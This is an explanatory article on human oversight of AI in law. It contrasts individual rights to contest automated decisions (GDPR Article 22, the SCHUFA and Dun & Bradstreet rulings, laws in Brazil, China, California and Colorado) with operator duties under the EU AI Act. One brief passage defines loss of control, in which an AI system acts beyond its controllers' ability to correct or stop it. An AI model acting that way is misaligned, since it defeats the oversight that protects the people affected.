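# Rights to Contest AI Decisions and Duties to Control AI Systems: Two Approaches to Human Oversight in Law

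## What are the two meanings of human oversight in AI law?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that people should keep some control over what an AI system does. Laws use the phrase for two different arrangements, contest rights and operator duties. A contest right is a person's legal right to demand an explanation of an automated decision about them, to have a human review it, or to challenge it. An operator duty is a legal duty on those who build or run an AI system to monitor it, intervene in it or stop it. Contest rights grew out of European data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. Operator duties come more from product safety law.

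A bank might use an AI system to screen online loan applications. The system scores each application, and an applicant can receive a refusal within seconds without anyone at the bank having looked at the application.

Under a contest right, the applicant can ask for the bank's reasons for that refusal, insist that a member of staff look at the case again, and argue that the answer was wrong. Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, deals with solely automated decisions, meaning those an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes that precede the regulation's articles, gives a similar example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application. But the applicant can contest only their own refusal. If the system has turned down sound borrowers for months and none of them asks for a review, the system continues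 to operate.

An operator duty applies to the bank whether or not anyone complains. The bank must assign competent people to watch the system, and those people must be able to overrule a score and switch the system off. The AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, splits this work between the developer that builds the system, which the Act calls the provider, and the deployer that uses it in its own work, as the bank does here. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design systems that people can oversee, including through a "stop" button or something similar. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must staff that oversight and carry it out. "Operator" is a convenient word for both, although the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page also include importers and distributors.

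These duties apply only to high-risk AI, which means AI used in areas that the law lists as sensitive, such as hiring and credit. The bank's system qualifies because, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, software that scores a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or a mortgage is high-risk. Software that only handles complaints about loan decisions is not.

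### Four questions for any oversight law

We can distinguish the two approaches in any statute by asking who holds the power, what it applies to, what triggers it, and what happens next. Asking these questions also identifies a third arrangement, the shutdown order, in which a government orders a company to suspend, limit or switch off an AI model or system.

| | Contest right | Operator duty | Shutdown order |
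|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | The person whom the decision affects | The developer and the deployer | The state |
| Over what? | One decision | A whole system | A whole system or model |
| What triggers it? | That person's request, after the decision | Use of the system, then any sign of risk | An official's or a court's decision |
| What follows? | Reasons, a human review, perhaps a new decision | Monitoring, an override, a halt | The company must suspend, limit or switch off |

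Lawyers disagree about one of these cells. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out two possible readings of the GDPR rule, as a right that someone has to invoke or as a prohibition. If it is a prohibition, a bank that lets software refuse loans outside the permitted cases breaks the law even if the applicant never objects. Even then, a human reviews the decision only on request.

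*The right to human decision*, a paper on the ethics guidelines that many governments have adopted, distinguishes the right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer from two related rights: to opt out of AI decision-making beforehand, and to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Only the last applies without a request from the applicant. The paper also warns that the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is often unclear and will blur further as people and software decide together, which is a problem for any law that depends on that line.

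Risk triggers an operator duty. When a bank has reason to think that its system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 requires the bank to tell the developer and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) and to suspend use. Applicants have no role in this process, and Article 26 gives a refused applicant no right to demand the suspension. The weakness is that the organisation that profits from running the system also has the power to stop it. As a concession, banks satisfy the Act's monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

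A shutdown order takes the choice away from the operator. The AI Act contains a limited version of such an order. Police who search for a suspect by running recorded images through a biometric identification system generally need permission from a judge or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. If permission is refused, they must immediately stop that use and delete the data linked to it. The refusal halts only one use in one investigation, so it is much narrower than an order to switch off a model that millions of people rely on.

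The loan system is an easy case for all four questions because it does one job. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same model might draft the bank's letters and write another firm's software. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and laws that single them out usually identify them by the computing power used in training. The AI Act's definitions do not include "frontier model". Its nearest term is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines "systemic risk" as a danger specific to those capabilities that can spread at scale through whatever others build on the model.

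The list also does not define loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Unlike a wrong refusal, loss of control may involve no decision about a particular person that they could contest. An operator duty like the one in Article 14 also depends on a stop button that does not work in this situation.

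### The gate and the switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the human's role in each arrangement more exactly. Engineers and lawyers often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but Baum and Laux think this spatial metaphor hides the person's causal role, which is what matters. A human is constitutive of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is corrective if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch.

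In one set-up, the bank's system drafts each refusal and a loan officer must press "confirm" before it goes out. In another, the refusal goes out after ten minutes unless the officer cancels it. If the officer goes home early, no refusals leave the bank in the first set-up and all of them do in the second, even though the two jobs may feel much the same to the officer. On Baum and Laux's account, the human's role differs in kind between the two, although a well-known scale of automation puts them on neighbouring rungs, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

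The test is whether a decision needs a person's action to take effect, regardless of how carefully that person acts. An officer who presses "confirm" four hundred times a day without reading still counts as a gate.

Baum and Laux compare the two European provisions. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read that wording as requiring a person in the decision chain, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a means of intervening and someone prepared and positioned to use it. They conclude that a well-designed means of intervening may protect people better than the human involvement the GDPR's wording seems to require, since an officer who rubber-stamps refusals could be in the decision chain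 without protecting anyone. They say an overseer's monitoring and intervention should "substantially" reduce the risks from the AI, but admit that this threshold is hard to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

The comparison is persuasive about those two phrases, but it fits contest rights and operator duties less neatly. Baum and Laux base their reading of Article 22 on its first paragraph, while the right to human review is in the third, and that review happens after the decision. A staff member who reopens a refusal at the applicant's request is not a gate, because the refusal did not need their approval to take effect. Their causal role is corrective, much like that of the bank's own overseer, and differs mainly in who starts the review. A gate does, however, affect whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If an officer genuinely considers every refusal before it goes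 out, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant loses the right to ask for a human under that article. The AI Act also contains a gate. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Of the four questions, what triggers the human's involvement is therefore a better guide to the kind of law than the human's place in the chain.

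Baum and Laux count three kinds of intervention as corrective, which differ in timing. A supervisor who watches refusals live can stop one before it takes effect. An auditor who reads last week's refusals can only change how the system treats future applicants. A manager can also forbid the system in advance to refuse loans below a certain size, and Baum and Laux expect advance rules like this to matter most for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to watch. A review at the applicant's request doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because it happens after the decision, like the audit, but can still undo it.

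One person can also hold both positions. A loan officer who confirms each refusal and is also the bank's named overseer is checking their own work, and may have gradually come to trust the score. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, which the bank can address by placing an independent overseer at another level or by showing the officer where their judgement departs from a separate benchmark. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise argue for several layers: people who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who monitor the system's aggregate behaviour, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. They warn that bad design can create an illusion of control, in which staff are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They define human oversight as monitoring and intervention by people whom an organisation has assigned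 to the task. This sense of the term covers only the operator's side and gives the refused applicant no role.

### Both approaches in one statute

The EU has enacted both kinds of oversight. The AI Act, which imposes the operator duties, also gives individuals a right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. People seriously affected by a decision are entitled to an explanation from the deployer of the role a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. This right does not include human review, as the GDPR's safeguards do, but it covers more decisions, including those a loan officer makes based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that people who do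 not know why a lender refused them cannot challenge the refusal.

The two approaches can support each other. Article 26 obliges the bank to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, and applicants who don't know that have little reason to contest a decision. It also obliges deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which should help a bank that has to explain a refusal. A run of successful challenges, in turn, is good evidence that a system needs attention. The approaches can fairly be called rivals in emphasis and design, that is, in whom a legislature trusts to notice that something has gone wrong, but they do not contradict each other.

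For now, an applicant in the EU is protected more by rights to contest decisions than by duties to control systems. The GDPR already applies. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The rules for stand-alone systems such as the bank's will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Until then the bank owes no operator duties under Articles 14 and 26. The right to an explanation under Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable, *Article 113*, does not list it among the postponed provisions. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules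 that classify systems as high-risk, so whether a refused applicant can rely on it before December 2027 is open to argument.

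## How does a right to contest an automated decision work?

The right began in France with the data protection law of 6 January 1978, which followed a public outcry over SAFARI, a government plan to link citizens' files across ministries. Article 2 barred judges from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any ruling that assessed that person's behaviour. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

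The EU adopted the softer rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to grant people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered only processing meant to evaluate something about the person, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission had warned in 1992 that software produces results that look objective, and that an official may give them too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. Article 15 led to hardly any court cases.

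Article 22 of the GDPR replaced the earlier directive's rule in May 2018 and binds companies directly, without a national law. The rule is no longer limited to decisions based on evaluating personal traits, and explicit consent is now a ground for allowing automated decisions. Article 22 also adds two safeguards that the directive did not name, human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

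### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR governs only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 22 therefore doesn't cover a bank's decision to refuse a loan to a limited company if the bank's software made the decision using only the company's accounts. The refused consumer can easily meet the requirement that personal data be involved.

There must also be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define, and the bank must have reached it without meaningful human involvement. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output does not count as meaningful involvement.

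The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Dan Cooper and colleagues at the law firm Covington explain in Privacy Laws & Business (2025) that legal effects typically concern someone's legal status, entitlements or contractual rights, while online credit applications and automated recruitment are examples of similarly significant effects. Article 22 can apply whether or not the decision involves profiling. For example, a speeding fine based purely on a camera's evidence is an automated decision without profiling, but it becomes profiling if the authority also tracks the driver's habits over time and sets the fine accordingly.

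Even when all these conditions are met, an organisation may automate in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Privacy Laws & Business points out that the exceptions do not include a company's "legitimate interests", the flexible ground that businesses use for much of their other data processing. Even a decision that falls within an exception may not be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consented or a law allows it on grounds of substantial public interest.

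Most of the argument is about the contract exception, because "necessary" can be interpreted in many ways. Under the narrow reading in the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if the bank could reach the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. Under the same guidelines, a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software for the first sift. A small lender with a few dozen applications a week would struggle to show that it needs automation for the same reason.

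An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least offer the person human intervention, a chance to state their view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The GDPR's general rules give the organisation one month to respond to a request, or longer in complex cases. Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be independent of the team that runs the system, and it does not entitle the applicant to a different answer.

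Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), a review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, covers more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents. It found that courts and regulators judged whether a decision was "solely" automated by looking at the whole organisation around it, including reporting lines and staff training, not just at whether a person was involved. They also often applied the GDPR's other rules, such as those on fairness and transparency, to systems that fell outside Article 22, so human involvement did not exempt a system from the regulation altogether.

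In two Amsterdam judgments of March 2021, whether Article 22 applied depended on how much humans had been involved in the decisions. The ride-hailing company Ola let software deduct money from drivers' earnings with nobody involved, and the court applied Article 22. Uber had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, but the court accepted its claim that a specialist team had made those decisions, and did not apply the article. In 2023 an appeal court disagreed, finding that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic. It applied the same legal test but examined the employees' work more closely.

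### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Suppose a bank buys its credit scores from a credit agency. The agency's software produces the score, and someone at the bank signs the refusal. The bank can then argue that a human made the decision, while the agency can argue that it didn't decide anything. Germany's Federal Court of Justice broadly accepted the agency's argument in 2014, under the EU's earlier data protection directive, in a case about SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency.

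The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division in December 2023, in another case about SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for access to the data it held and asked it to correct data the applicant said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret.

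The Court found that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated and plainly profiling. Its effect on the applicant was sufficient because the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer's application when the score is too low.

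The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to question the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA, which does know, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. After the ruling, an agency whose scores influence decisions that strongly must itself qualify for one of the three exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, but expressed serious doubts that the relevant provision was valid.

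The ruling makes it much harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human reviewer. Even if a loan officer confirms every refusal, the score may still count as a solely automated decision because of how the officer uses it. The Court did not say, however, how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. The article clearly covers a score that settles nearly every case and probably does not cover one that a lender weighs against income, savings and an interview, but many lenders fall between the two. The Court was also addressing a gap in legal protection between two separate companies, so its reasoning applies less clearly to a bank that scores its own customers.

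### A prohibition or a right to object?

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether that phrase prohibits such decisions or creates a right that someone must invoke, the two readings that Thouvenin and colleagues set out.

EU law treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition rather than a right to object. Regulators adopted this reading in their 2018 guidelines, and the Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA, describing the provision as a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke individually. For practical purposes that settles the matter, at least under the present wording. The exceptions also support this reading, since it would be strange to list explicit consent as a condition for automated decisions if organisations could make them freely until someone complained. Those who favoured the right to object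 could point to the word "right" and to the article's place in the chapter on individual rights.

*The right to human decision* distinguishes the rights to contest, to opt out and to exclude machines, which makes the dispute easier to follow. A right that people must invoke is in effect an opt-out, while a prohibition is closer to exclusion, though the exceptions in Article 22 are wide enough that banks can often automate anyway. People can then contest the automated decisions that the exceptions allow, so Article 22, read as a prohibition, combines exclusion with a right to contest. Its consent exception also works somewhat like an opt-out, because applicants can prevent automation by withholding consent if the bank has no other exception to rely on. The 1978 French rule for judges was a purer form of exclusion, with no exception for consent.

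The forms help different people. An opt-out is useful only to applicants who know about the software in advance, and a right to contest helps only those who suspect afterwards that something went wrong. Exclusion covers everyone, including applicants who would have preferred a quick automated decision. Governments that endorse "human decision" in general terms often don't specify which form they mean. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the endorsers. The paper defines the shared idea as review by humans who have final authority over the decision, which is more than a right to complain.

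### What must an organisation explain?

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the reason for it. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but Article 22 does not, and a recital cannot create an obligation by itself. Articles 13 to 15 do require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, both in advance and when someone asks for their data.

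Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that people had only a limited right to be informed. In their view, the GDPR guaranteed a general account of how a system works, which a bank can write before anyone applies, but not the reasons for a particular refusal. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. An applicant who receives only a general description of credit scoring does not know which fact about them to dispute.

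In February 2025, the Court of Justice took a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for the logic involved, but Dun & Bradstreet withheld some of it as a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result in their own case, because they could not effectively use their Article 22 rights without one.

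The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in terms they can understand. The person should be able to tell which of their data it used. As Privacy Laws & Business reports, the Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court did not prescribe a format, but it suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The bank's applicant, for example, might learn that they would have been approved with one fewer missed payment on file. That would help them challenge the refusal, since they could check whether the missed payment happened, but it would help much less if they think missed payments should count for less.

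Trade secrets can limit the right but do not override it. A company that wants to protect its method may have to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person gets to see, so Dun & Bradstreet could not make that decision itself.

This right to an explanation still applies only to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant doesn't have this right, but Article 86 of the AI Act may help because it also covers decisions in which a person took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Covington lawyers call the provision narrower than the GDPR's access right. It does cover fewer systems, but it allows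 for more human involvement in the decision. Since Article 86 only fills gaps in other EU law, and the Court has now found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, Article 86 will probably be used mainly for decisions in which people and software both played a part.

It is unclear how much disclosure a court could order under Article 86. In Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24), a customer disputed mobile phone bills that software had generated. The Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 entitles consumers to an understandable explanation of the billing algorithm and whether judges may demand the source code. The case was pending in October 2025. It is an awkward test of Article 86 because phone billing is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

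### The proposed changes to Article 22

The EU is now considering whether to rewrite Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. It is still going through the legislature. The Council adopted a separate omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

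The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only in the three permitted cases. This appears to restate the prohibition reading, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, saw it as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the Commission's text, automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision, which would undo much of the narrow reading in the 2018 guidelines. A small lender with a few dozen applications a week could then rely on the exception about as easily as a large one.

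Member states have partly reversed this in the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, but they later returned in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject" wording and kept the rights to human intervention, to state a view and to contest the decision. But its explanatory recital kept the Commission's position on necessity, which is that a company may automate a decision that a human could have taken, although it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems. A June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) has the same passage.

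Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The position also affects Article 22 indirectly, because it keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission had proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person, which would have narrowed the scope of the whole GDPR. Negotiations over a final text can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

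Until then, the 2016 wording remains in force. If the final law follows the May and June drafts, the refused applicant will keep all the rights they now have once the decision is made, but the bank will find it easier to justify leaving that decision to software. The applicant's protection would then depend more on asking for a review.

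## How did this right spread to countries outside Europe?

Most legislatures outside Europe that adopted the right borrowed it from a European text, though not always from the GDPR. South Africa's version, passed in 2013, three years before the GDPR, followed the EU's 1995 directive. Nigeria followed Article 22 of the GDPR in 2023, while China and Quebec wrote rules that differ from both. In July 2021, the Future of Privacy Forum's *At the intersection of AI and Data Protection law* compared seven jurisdictions. The EU, Brazil and South Africa had a specific rule on automated decisions, and China had one in draft. Japan, South Korea and India's bill had none, although South Korea has since added one.

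The table covers seven laws. It includes the UK's because the UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it in 2025.

| Law | Trigger | Must a human do the review? | Are reasons owed? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, LGPD, Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | No | Criteria and procedures, on request, subject to trade secrets | Data protection authority (ANPD), courts |
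| South Africa, POPIA, section 71 | A solely automated decision based on a profile, with legal or substantial effects | No, but the person can make representations in contract cases | Enough about the logic to make those representations | Information Regulator, courts |
| Kenya, Data Protection Act, section 35 | A solely automated decision with legal or significant effects | Only if the person asks for a new decision that is not solely automated | Written notice that the decision was automated; 2021 regulations add the logic involved | Data Commissioner |
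| Nigeria, Data Protection Act, section 37 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, on request | Not under section 37 | Data Protection Commission, courts |
| China, PIPL, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major impact on the person's rights and interests | Not stated, but the person can refuse a solely automated decision | Yes, on request | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, courts |
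| Quebec, private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Any solely automated decision that uses personal information | An employee able to review the decision must hear the person | Yes, on request | Commission d'accès à l'information |
| UK, GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, on request | Information about the decision; the logic involved, on an access request | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), courts |

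### What a refused applicant can demand

In Brazil, an applicant refused a loan by an automated system can ask for a review, but a human doesn't have to do it. In 2019 lawmakers passed a paragraph requiring that a human do the review, but the president vetoed it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), the stated reasons included harm to the business models of several companies, notably start-ups. Congress upheld the veto, and *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*, a notice from Brazil's state-owned IT company Serpro, explains that another machine may therefore do the review. A second automated review can still help an applicant who has corrected a mistake in their file, but it is much less useful to one who thinks the model treats people like them unfairly.

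Brazil's law is more generous in other respects. A decision need only affect the person's interests, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers a wider trigger than the GDPR's. Under the English text in CEFET-MG's *LGPD Traduzida* (2024), the regulator may audit a bank's system for discrimination if the bank withholds its criteria as trade secrets. One person's request can therefore lead to an inspection of the whole system. *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* (Furtado, 2025) reports that the regulator was still working out how to apply Article 20 in May 2025, when it summarised responses to a public consultation on the article.

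Section 71 of South Africa's act covers only decisions based on a profile of the person, such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. But its wording, "him, her or it" in acts.co.za's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), also covers companies, because South African law treats information about them as personal information too. A small firm refused a loan by software can therefore rely on section 71, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals. A lender may automate decisions connected with a contract if it lets the applicant make representations and explains enough of the logic for them to do so. Section 71 does not require a human to read those representations.

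Kenya's and Nigeria's laws are closer to the GDPR. Both give people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, with the GDPR's three exceptions. Nigeria's law repeats the GDPR's safeguards, including human intervention. Kenya's adds a notice requirement that Article 22 lacks. A lender, for example, must tell an applicant in writing that software alone made the decision, which alerts people who would otherwise have no reason to question it. The applicant can then ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated.

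Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests, and can reject the decision if it was made by automated means alone. This right has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so on paper it is stronger than the EU rule. But the article doesn't specify what the company must do after a person rejects a decision. The natural reading is that a human must then decide, but a lender might argue that it can stop dealing with the applicant. Article 24 also requires companies to keep automated decisions transparent and their results fair, and forbids unreasonable differences in price. These requirements apply whether or not anyone complains, so they work like operator duties.

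Quebec lets a company automate any decision, provided that it informs the person affected and hears their case. The company must disclose that the decision was solely automated no later than when it announces the result. On request, it must also give the reasons, the main factors and the personal information it used. The person can then put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. Section 12.1 has no threshold of significance, so these rights apply without a dispute over whether a decision, such as refusing a phone contract, is important enough. Its weakness is that it does not expressly require the employee to review the decision.

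The UK has moved away from reading Article 22 as a prohibition. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they inform the person and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The remaining restrictions apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a change from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define meaningful human involvement.

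The act has an unusual rule that lets the police omit the normal safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so the person gets a human review without asking for one and may never know about it.

### Major laws without the right

Several large economies, including Japan and Singapore, have data protection laws but no general right to contest an automated decision. Singapore's law relies on consent, notice and correction. In its 2024 guidelines on AI, the Singaporean regulator encourages companies to explain their systems but does not require them to review decisions.

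India's 2023 act lets people access, correct and erase their data and complain about its misuse. Rules issued under the act in 2025 require companies that the government designates as significant to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

Australia has chosen a disclosure rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions software makes or substantially helps to make. An applicant refused by a bank can learn from its policy that it uses software, but cannot demand a review on the basis of that disclosure.

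Automated decisions are still regulated despite these gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum found that all seven laws and bills in its comparison defined personal data and its processing broadly enough to cover such decisions. An applicant in Japan can ask a lender what data it holds and correct an error, but has no right to make the lender decide again.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal data protection law, but since the 1970s lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. California and Colorado are adding rights specific to automated decisions, which apply in both states from 1 January 2027.

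California's rules came from its privacy regulator. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) put the wider package into effect on 1 January 2026 and gave businesses another year to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers software that "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and hiring. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that human involvement takes a system outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is close to the one European regulators adopted in 2018.

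A business in California can choose between letting people opt out of the automated process beforehand and letting them appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the result. The reviewer must consider the information that the person submits, according to the National Law Review. A company that uses software solely to assess whether job applicants can do the work need not offer either option if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Bank customers may also gain little, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

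Colorado enacted a right to human review in 2024, but it has never taken effect. The legislature first postponed the act's start to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April, a court paused enforcement at the joint request of the state's attorney general and the plaintiffs (Proskauer, *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, 2026). In May, the state replaced the act.

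The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to any decision that software "materially influences", even if a human makes it. An applicant is covered, for example, if a loan officer confirms a refusal because of a low score. Within 30 days the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and the applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review". The act defines that phrase in more detail than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to that output.

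However, the lender owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act had limited review to what was technically feasible, so the new wording makes it easier for a company to refuse because of cost. Applicants can correct wrong facts in their file but not the score itself. They also cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

Both the detailed rules and the court case are unfinished. The attorney general published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered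 only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The court has ordered xAI to request an injunction within 28 days of the final rules, including rules under a replacement law (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*). A new challenge could therefore begin soon after the right takes effect.

### Why the right spread

One common explanation is that governments adopted the right to improve their chances of getting an EU adequacy decision. In such a decision, the European Commission finds that a country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's, which lets companies send data there without further safeguards. European regulators' 2018 checklist for these decisions includes safeguards on automated decisions.

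In practice, the European Commission has not required countries to have this right before granting an adequacy decision. Japan obtained its decision in 2019 without a general right of this kind, and South Korea obtained one in 2021, before it had the right. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its decision for the UK, after Parliament had replaced Article 22. South Africa legislated for the right in 2013 but still had no adequacy decision ten years later. Hope of a decision may have encouraged some governments to pass a data protection law, but it does not explain well why those laws include this right.

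The treaty explanation is even weaker. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, is open to countries outside Europe, but its 1981 text has no right concerning automated decisions. A 2018 protocol, which turns the treaty into Convention 108+, adds one. People may not be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless their views are considered, and they can ask for the reasoning behind it. The protocol needed 38 ratifications to enter into force and still did not have them in 2025. Of the seven jurisdictions in the table, only the UK is a party to the original convention. Convention 108+ may have given drafters a model, but it could not have obliged the other six to adopt the right.

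The legal scholar Anu Bradford's term "Brussels effect" describes two ways EU rules spread abroad. Multinational companies may apply them worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several, and governments may copy them into their own law. *Mapping Global Data Law* (Hennemann, Lienemann and Spirkl, 2022) found that the number of jurisdictions with comprehensive data protection laws had almost doubled in a decade. It attributes part of the growth to the GDPR, whose influence it describes as strongest in the Global South, though arguably fading as China and the United States make their own rules. The timing of the Kenyan and Nigerian laws fits this account. But the count doesn't show how many of these laws include a right like the one in Article 22, since a government can copy most of the GDPR and leave that article out.

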